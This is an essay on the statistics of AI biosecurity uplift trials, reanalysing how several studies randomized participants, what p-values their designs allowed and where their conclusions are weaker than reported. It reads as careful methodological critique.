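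The team had registered a one-sided z-test, which compares two proportions using a bell curve. So few people completed all three core tasks that the team switched to a one-sided Fisher's exact test before anyone saw results by arm. Fisher's exact test is itself a permutation test. It treats the nine people who completed the core tasks as fixed and calculates how often a random choice of 77 people out of 153 would include at least four of them, the number in the model arm. This would happen 75.9% of the time, so p = 0.759.

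This test shuffles people freely across the two sessions, so it doesn't exactly match the trial's own randomization. The difference is negligible for the main outcome. If the sessions had 76 and 77 people, each split as evenly as possible, shuffling within sessions would give a p-value between about 0.75 and 0.77, whichever sessions the nine people attended.

The small number of completions matters far more. With nine in total, these were the p-values the trial could have produced:

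| Completions in the model arm, out of nine | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 0.508 |
| **4** | **0.759** |

The model arm would have needed eight of the nine completions for a significant result at 0.05, and no choice of test could have made up for so few completions. The result is compatible with a substantial effect in either direction, since the team's 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

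Switching from the z-test mattered more for one individual task, which 53 of 77 people completed with the models and 42 of 76 without them. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.059, but the z-test would have given 0.042. As in the 12-person example, the gap comes mainly from ties, and the mid-p value is about 0.044. With the z-test, 53 or more completions in the group with the models would have counted as significant, although random assignment alone produces such a result 5.9% of the time.

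Two other analyses of this task favored the models more strongly. A one-sided log-rank test, which compares how quickly people in each arm finish, gave p = 0.012. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.025 among the 64 people in each arm who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished everything early. The second result is less convincing than it looks because the arm could affect both attendance and finishing early. The team also did not correct for testing four individual tasks, because each measured a distinct skill in their view. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would raise 0.025 to 0.10.

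Adjusting for nonverbal reasoning measured at baseline could have made the comparison more precise. Reasoning scores predicted success on this task, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation, and adjusting for them would have reduced the variance by roughly 9%, about the same as adding 15 participants. But the team gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. A future trial could give it before assignment.

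The best case for uplift rests on the ordinal outcome, the furthest step each person reached. The team fitted a separate proportional-odds model for each of four tasks, with the arm as the only predictor, and obtained probabilities of 81% to 96% that the AI models helped. These Bayesian probabilities combine the data with prior assumptions. The team used weak priors, so the probabilities correspond very roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04.

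A randomization test would add most here. The analyst would shuffle the arm labels within sessions, keep each person's four results together, and recalculate a rank statistic for each task. The analyst would then sum the four statistics to test whether the model arm's lead across all the tasks was larger than random assignment would explain. Four separate statistical models can't test this, because the same people did all four tasks and a few strong participants could put their arm ahead on every one.

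Counting completed tasks would be even simpler. From the published rates, people completed an average of 1.95 of the five tasks with the models and 1.70 without them. After the trial, the team instead pooled the tasks with a Bayesian model and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the Bayesian model estimated 1.32 because it let results on the other tasks influence the estimate. A randomization test of the difference of 0.25 tasks wouldn't assume anything about how similar the tasks are, but it would need each person's results, not just the totals.

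The two arms worked in different spaces, so none of these tests can separate the effect of the models from the effect of the space. Contamination was a smaller problem. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's chat transcripts. The models often gave wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. Rodriguez and colleagues also used lab notebooks to recode one intermediate step, which cut the number of people in the model arm counted as getting it right from 56 to 33. Anyone reanalyzing the steps should therefore first recode both arms in the same way.

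### Alternating the same people between conditions

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe people with the models as 4.16 times "more accurate", but this confuses odds with accuracy. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with the models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

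Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the eight sets over two months. The published numbers of questions and of people per question imply 394 attempts, or about 39 per person. The researchers alternated each person between working with and without the models instead of randomizing each attempt, so someone who began with the models used them on their first task, third task and so on.

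Under this rule, each person could have followed only two sequences, one starting with the models and the other without them. The number of possible allocations therefore depends on how the researchers chose the starting conditions:

| Choice of starting conditions | Possible allocations | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each person | 1,024 | 0.002 |
| A draw of five names out of ten | 252 | 0.008 |
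| The researchers' own decision | 1 | 1 |

Participants looked up their starting condition in a shared spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether anyone filled it in at random.

If coin flips decided which condition each person started in, the analyst can run the randomization test on ten differences, each person's average score with the models minus their average without them. If the models had no effect, starting in the other condition would have swapped a person's two averages, so each redraw of the coin flips changes the sign of some of the differences. If all ten people did better with the models, only one of the 1,024 possible allocations would give a total that large, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.001. An effect as large as the reported one could well pass this test.

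The usual analysis is a mixed-effects model, which Gupta and colleagues list as this study's method when comparing it with their own. Such a model can account for differences in people's ability and in question difficulty, so it needn't treat 394 attempts as coming from 394 separate people. But its confidence interval still depends on assumptions about how answers vary, and ten people provide little data for estimating how much people differ. The sign-flip test doesn't require this estimate.

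Alternation could also have given one person the easier question sets mostly on turns with the models, and neither analysis removes that risk. Participants always moved on to the set with the fewest completed attempts, so this could have happened if the sets came up in a regular order. Flipping a coin before every attempt would have prevented any consistent pattern, and 39 attempts would have given each person about 550 billion possible sequences instead of two.

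The other 47 people had a science or engineering background and did the coding and longer tasks, usually one each, with about 15 people per task. The researchers randomly assigned them to a task and a condition, so the randomization test here shuffles the condition labels within each task.

The largest difference in the study was on one of these tasks, where scores averaged 0.778 with the models and 0.167 without them. Those averages fit seven successes among nine people with the models and one among six without, which would account for all 15 participants. If that is what happened, there are 5,005 ways to choose which nine people get the models, and 175 of them put at least seven of the eight successes in the model group. The one-sided p-value is 0.035. The two-sided p-value is 0.041 if the analyst counts differences at least as large in the other direction, and 0.070 if they double the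 one-sided value.

So even the largest difference is only moderate evidence by itself, and it was one of ten. On another long task, the people without the models scored slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.53. The study's case for uplift depends mostly on the consistent advantage across question sets, and therefore on the ten people who alternated.

### Amazon's three groups

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the more than 2,000 who registered, and sorted them by background into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Each domain had three groups. One worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, one never used the model, and one used it from the start.

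The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of people with and without experience of language models. They call the study a randomized controlled trial in a comparison table, but they never describe a random draw. A program could have drawn names within each level of experience, or a coordinator could have moved people around until the groups looked similar. An outsider can reproduce the first procedure but not the second, which would require using worst-case p-values over every plausible assignment rule. The total number of participants is also slightly uncertain, since the published group sizes add up to 531 rather than 527.

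Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The researchers called in an extra grader when two experts differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on an estimated probability, and then averaged the grades. A difference counted as material uplift only if it was significant in a Wilcoxon test after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the scale's range (one point on an 11-point scale). It had to meet both conditions in two comparisons, one for plans written from scratch and one for revised plans.

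Only the radiological domain met the criteria for material uplift. In response, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer crossed the threshold in a follow-up test, but they don't give the size of that test.

For plans written from scratch, the natural randomization test compares the group that used the model from the start with everyone else's first-day plans. The analyst would redraw the groups within each domain and level of AI experience, keep each person's grades together, and record the largest studentized difference across the metrics. If the researchers did draw names within levels of experience, the result should be close to an ordinary test's, because averaging four or more grades produces many possible scores and few ties, and every group had at least 35 people. The randomization test would therefore check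 the assignment procedure much more than the shape of the scores.

Studentizing matters here because the groups are unequal. In the radiological domain, 35 people used the model from the start and 85 didn't. If the first group's scores had twice the variance of the second's, a randomization test on the plain difference in means would reject the null hypothesis about 9% of the time when the true average difference was zero.

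The group of 35 is also a concern because it may have lost participants. The other two radiological groups had 43 and 42 people, and the groups in the other domains all had between 44 and 49. The published total covers only "usable" participants, so the trial may have started with more. If the group of 35 had begun with 43, the eight lost would be 19% of the group. On an 11-point scale, the worst-case bounds on the difference in means would then be about 1.9 points wide, almost twice the one-point threshold. The group may instead be smaller because fewer people signed up. The number of people originally assigned to each group would be worth publishing, since the shortfall affects the only domain with a positive result.

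It is also unclear whether the researchers assigned individuals or whole sessions. Each facilitator supervised 5 to 15 people and knew whether they had the model, because facilitators had to delete phrases that revealed this. If everyone under one facilitator worked in the same condition, the test has to reassign whole groups. With 12 groups of about ten people, and four of the groups using the model, there would be only 495 possible allocations, so no p-value could fall below 0.002, even before correcting for the number of metrics.

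The comparison of revised plans doesn't support a randomization test, because everyone in it used the model on the second day. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test treats the order of the two days as if it had been randomized for each person. Since the rule for material uplift requires a significant result in both comparisons, the verdict depends partly on one that wasn't randomized. If the group without the model had also returned for a second day, the analyst could have compared how much the two groups improved and tested the difference by randomly reassigning who got the model for the revision.

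The finding of no material uplift in the other three domains is also weaker than the sample size suggests. In the chemical domain, the comparison of plans written from scratch had 45 people in one group and 92 in the other. If graders scored the five stages that participants had to plan, there were 29 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0017. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, a true difference of one point on a given metric would reach that threshold only about a third of the time. A joint test that allowed for the correlation between metrics would have more power, but ruling out a one-point difference would still require a confidence interval entirely below one point.

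### Anthropic's groups of 6, 10 and 12

Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a protocol. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each marking a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail. Six biologists worked with only the internet, 10 used Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 used Claude Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

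According to Anthropic, the Mythos Preview group wrote "significantly better" protocols than the internet-only group. It doesn't name the test or give a p-value. If the researchers had drawn the six and the 12 from the same 18 people, the number of possible allocations would be

18! / (6! × 12!) = 18,564

A randomization test could then give a one-sided p-value as low as 0.00005, and a computer could go through every allocation in under a second. The statistic should again be a studentized difference, since the groups are the same unequal sizes as in the earlier 18-person example.

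All this assumes that a random draw decided who joined which group. Anthropic calls the study an uplift trial and refers to arms and a control, but doesn't mention randomization. The groups could have formed in several ways:

| How the groups formed | Comparison with a valid randomization test | Possible allocations |
|---|---|---|
| One draw placed all 28 people | Mythos Preview against internet only | 18,564 |
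| One draw placed the first 16, and the Mythos Preview group came later | Opus 4.6 against internet only | 8,008 |
| The company recruited each group separately | None | None |

The second possibility is quite plausible, because Opus 4.6 is the older model and Anthropic may have tested it first. Someone who took part before Mythos Preview existed could not have used it, so no redraw could move them into that group. A program could still shuffle the 18 labels and print a p-value, but the p-value would have no connection to anything the researchers did.

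Comparisons across separate rounds seem risky. Anthropic also reports an earlier trial in which ten people used the older Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the people who later used Opus 4.6. The newer model probably wasn't worse. The Opus 4.5 group could spread the 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. Different participants or chance could also explain the gap. If separate rounds can differ by one failure in favor of the older model, the difference of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is weaker evidence than it first appears.

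A trial comparing six people with 12 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. A smaller effect would often go undetected, and when it did reach significance, the estimate would usually be too large.

Anthropic, though, had said that it would consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. They averaged 4.3, well above that threshold. A randomization test can't assess this criterion, because it tests differences between arms and the criterion applies only to the arm with the model. The uncertainty here is whether 12 biologists are typical of the people Anthropic is worried about.

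A randomization test also can't be applied to a second exercise, in which Anthropic recruited ten biologists and gave all of them the model, because there was no comparison group and so no assignment to redraw. External experts graded the biologists' work, and no plan met the company's standard for concern. Five runs in which Mythos Preview worked on the protocol by itself averaged 4.0 critical failures. The test can't include those runs either, because no person could have been assigned to that condition.

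### Earlier trials and the newest system cards

RAND's 2024 study of 15 teams was one of the first of these trials to use random assignment. According to Gupta and colleagues, the trial used models from the summer of 2023, and a t-test on the viability of the teams' plans gave p = 0.64. Because that p-value is so large, a randomization test that reassigned whole teams would be very unlikely to change the conclusion.

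A table in the Amazon paper compares 11 studies of this kind from 2023 to 2026, including the paper's own. For six of them, it names no significance test and lists only descriptive results or nothing. For the other five, the tests listed include t-tests, rank tests, exact tests for proportions and regression models, several of them from OpenAI's 2024 trial. The table lists no study that redrew its own assignments as a robustness check. The closest is the Active Site trial, which used Fisher's exact test, but that was the primary analysis and did not account for the two sessions.

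Some of the small studies in the table could still support such a test. A laboratory pilot with five people in each arm has 252 possible allocations if the researchers fixed the arm sizes, which allows a two-sided p-value as low as 0.008. In a 2025 trial of two Claude models, Anthropic had eight to ten people per condition and reported that people did 2.53 times as well with one model and 1.70 times as well with the other. Two arms of eight people would have 12,870 possible allocations. With a p-value from those allocations, readers could judge whether a ratio of 1.70 was likely to arise by chance, which they can't do from the ratio alone. The test again requires that the company assigned people at random.

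Newer system cards may not contain a trial to check. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the November 2026 card's descriptions of three biology evaluations. OpenAI built two of them. In one, the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, and in the other it develops new methods for computational biology. The third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out. All three test the model working alone, with no human participants or arms. There could still be a human trial elsewhere in the GPT-6.2 card or in another developer's autumn release. But a score from a model working alone can't replace a human trial, because people don't always use a model to its full ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher by themselves than novices did when using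 them.
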